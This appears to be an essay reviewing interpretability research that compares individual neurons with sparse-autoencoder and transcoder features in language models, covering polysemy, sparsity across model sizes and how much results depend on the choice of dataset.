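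*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several criteria. A unit may have coherent inputs, a short description or a single causal role, and it can meet one criterion but not another. Feature visualisation provides evidence about inputs. For the "John" neuron, a good set of optimised prompts would still show both password crackers and Gospels, and readers would have to work out what connects them. A pair of learned directions that separates the two topics would be more useful for finding texts about computer security, but the neuron is more informative about which word comes next.

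The two kinds of evidence can be useful together. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

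### When two meanings share a word

Some neurons look polysemantic because language reuses words. A neuron that is active for "bank" in a sentence about lenders and in one about rivers seems to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may only be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect in nine language models. They used 407 words with several meanings and compared the neurons that were active for pairs of sentences:

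| Pair of sentences | Example | Overlap between active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | "bank" as a lender in both | Highest |
| Same word, different meaning | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside | Second |
| Different word, same meaning | Two synonyms | Third |
| Different word, different meaning | Two unrelated words | Lowest |

In every model, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The effect weakened in deeper layers of GPT-2, as one would expect if the model gradually disambiguates the word.

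Ait Hou and Hwa then examined neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic. When the inputs contained words with several meanings, about 57 per cent of the pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word. After accounting for neurons that detect words, however, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer counted as polysemantic. The researchers call this range a conservative lower bound, but it leaves most of the apparent polysemanticity unexplained.

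SAEs don't remove the problem. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the SAE features active for these words responded about equally to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. Some of these features may not be word detectors, though. One responded equally to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on nearly half of all inputs. It is very unlikely to be detecting 232 particular words, and a feature for something unrelated, such as position in the sentence, would give the same result.

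A feature that detects a single word is easy to describe, which may be why SAE features got good descriptions in the random transformers that Heap and colleagues tested. Neurons and learned directions can therefore look more or less selective than they are, depending on how a measure treats repeated words.

### How many neurons matter

Another argument for neurons is that a model relies on only a few at a time. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set all but the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

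They then traced how each neuron interacts with others and sorted its strong activations into "modes", groups in which it does the same job. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also set up random directions as a baseline. The baseline matters because random directions looked as meaningful as single coordinates in the BERT study. If random directions also had few modes, that would reflect the grouping method rather than anything special about neurons.

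Their descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, but the inactive passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge is right 95 per cent of the time about both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, so only about 2 per cent of its picks would be active. A harder test would use inactive passages on closely related topics.

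The sparsity result also comes from one model. inneratom-ai, a group posting on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 models and asked how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary models (those without experts):

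| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are simpler therefore depends on what we count. The falling share supports the claim that individual neurons become more selective. The rising number makes it harder to work out everything a model does with one token, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. A particular behaviour can still have a small circuit, as subject–verb agreement does, because most of the neurons counted do something else.

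Tigges and colleagues tested a model in which one expert processes every token, and they left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included this shared expert in the count, the proportion of neurons kept rose from about 8 to 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12 per cent, which is still sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When it grouped those tokens by k-means and ignored the router's choices, the neurons appeared nearly as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Qwen model.

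### Where learned directions do better

The early case for sparse dictionaries came from automated scoring. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a LessWrong post, reported that learned features were easier to describe than neurons or random directions. An SAE has an advantage over neurons because its learned bias removes weak activations. The learned features still did better without the bias, so it wasn't the only reason for the result.

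Shabalin and Piotrowski gave neurons a similar advantage by keeping only the strongest activations for each token. They compared these neurons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features at the top of their activation range, but clearly less coherent across the whole range. A neuron's top examples are therefore a worse guide to its weaker responses than a transcoder feature's are.

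Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested transcoder features and neurons on 1,500 pairs of words. For each pair, they selected the unit of each type that best separated texts with the pair from texts without it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair 76 per cent of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons had separated the texts almost perfectly (an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect). A unit can therefore carry information about a concept even when the texts that activate it most strongly don't contain that concept.

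In other respects, the two kinds of unit overlap more than the dispute suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. They were also more likely to recur when the researchers trained the transcoder again from a different random start. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

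| Features in the transcoder | Features that recurred | Recurring features that matched a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Only 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million were stable, about as many as the layer has neuron poles (20,480), which a defender of neurons could cite as support. Under one of the two training methods, many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, and partly random dictionaries had also performed well in the sanity checks. But about half of the stable features in the largest dictionary matched no single neuron. These features are hard to dismiss as accidents of training, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them.

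A neuron feature isn't always an exact copy of its neuron. In the same layer, it was typically active about a third as often as the neuron, so it may pick out the clearest part of the neuron's response. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons were active, none of them specific to red. The transcoder had features for red that combined two to four neurons.

*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits and gives further examples of mixed inputs, from a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters. One neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The subunits it shows respond to narrower topics, such as sports scores and cell biology. The neuron for notation and prose still had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, so a high score doesn't rule out a mixture. These examples count against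 the idea that every neuron has coherent inputs, but they don't establish whether each neuron always adds the same thing.

### Which texts?

All these results depend on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which prompts and documents support the claims of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues. People study a model's internals partly to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post suggests testing neurons on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, on system prompts, on rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and on prompts designed to get around safety training.

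The post offers no new data, but the BERT study had already found that a unit's top examples can suggest a different meaning on each dataset. The objection also applies to SAEs and transcoders, perhaps even more strongly. They learn their directions from a particular collection of text, so changing the text can change the directions as well as their descriptions. A neuron and the vector it adds stay the same when the dataset changes, which is a practical advantage of judging neurons by their output.

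Optimised prompts can test part of the objection. Thompson and colleagues recommend them for exploring how a model's internals react to text slightly outside the usual distribution. If the strongest prompt for the "John" neuron were about neither passwords nor the Gospels but still made "John" more likely, it would support the output-based reading with text that didn't come from a corpus. If the prompt strongly activated the neuron but made an unrelated word likely instead, that reading would be wrong or incomplete.
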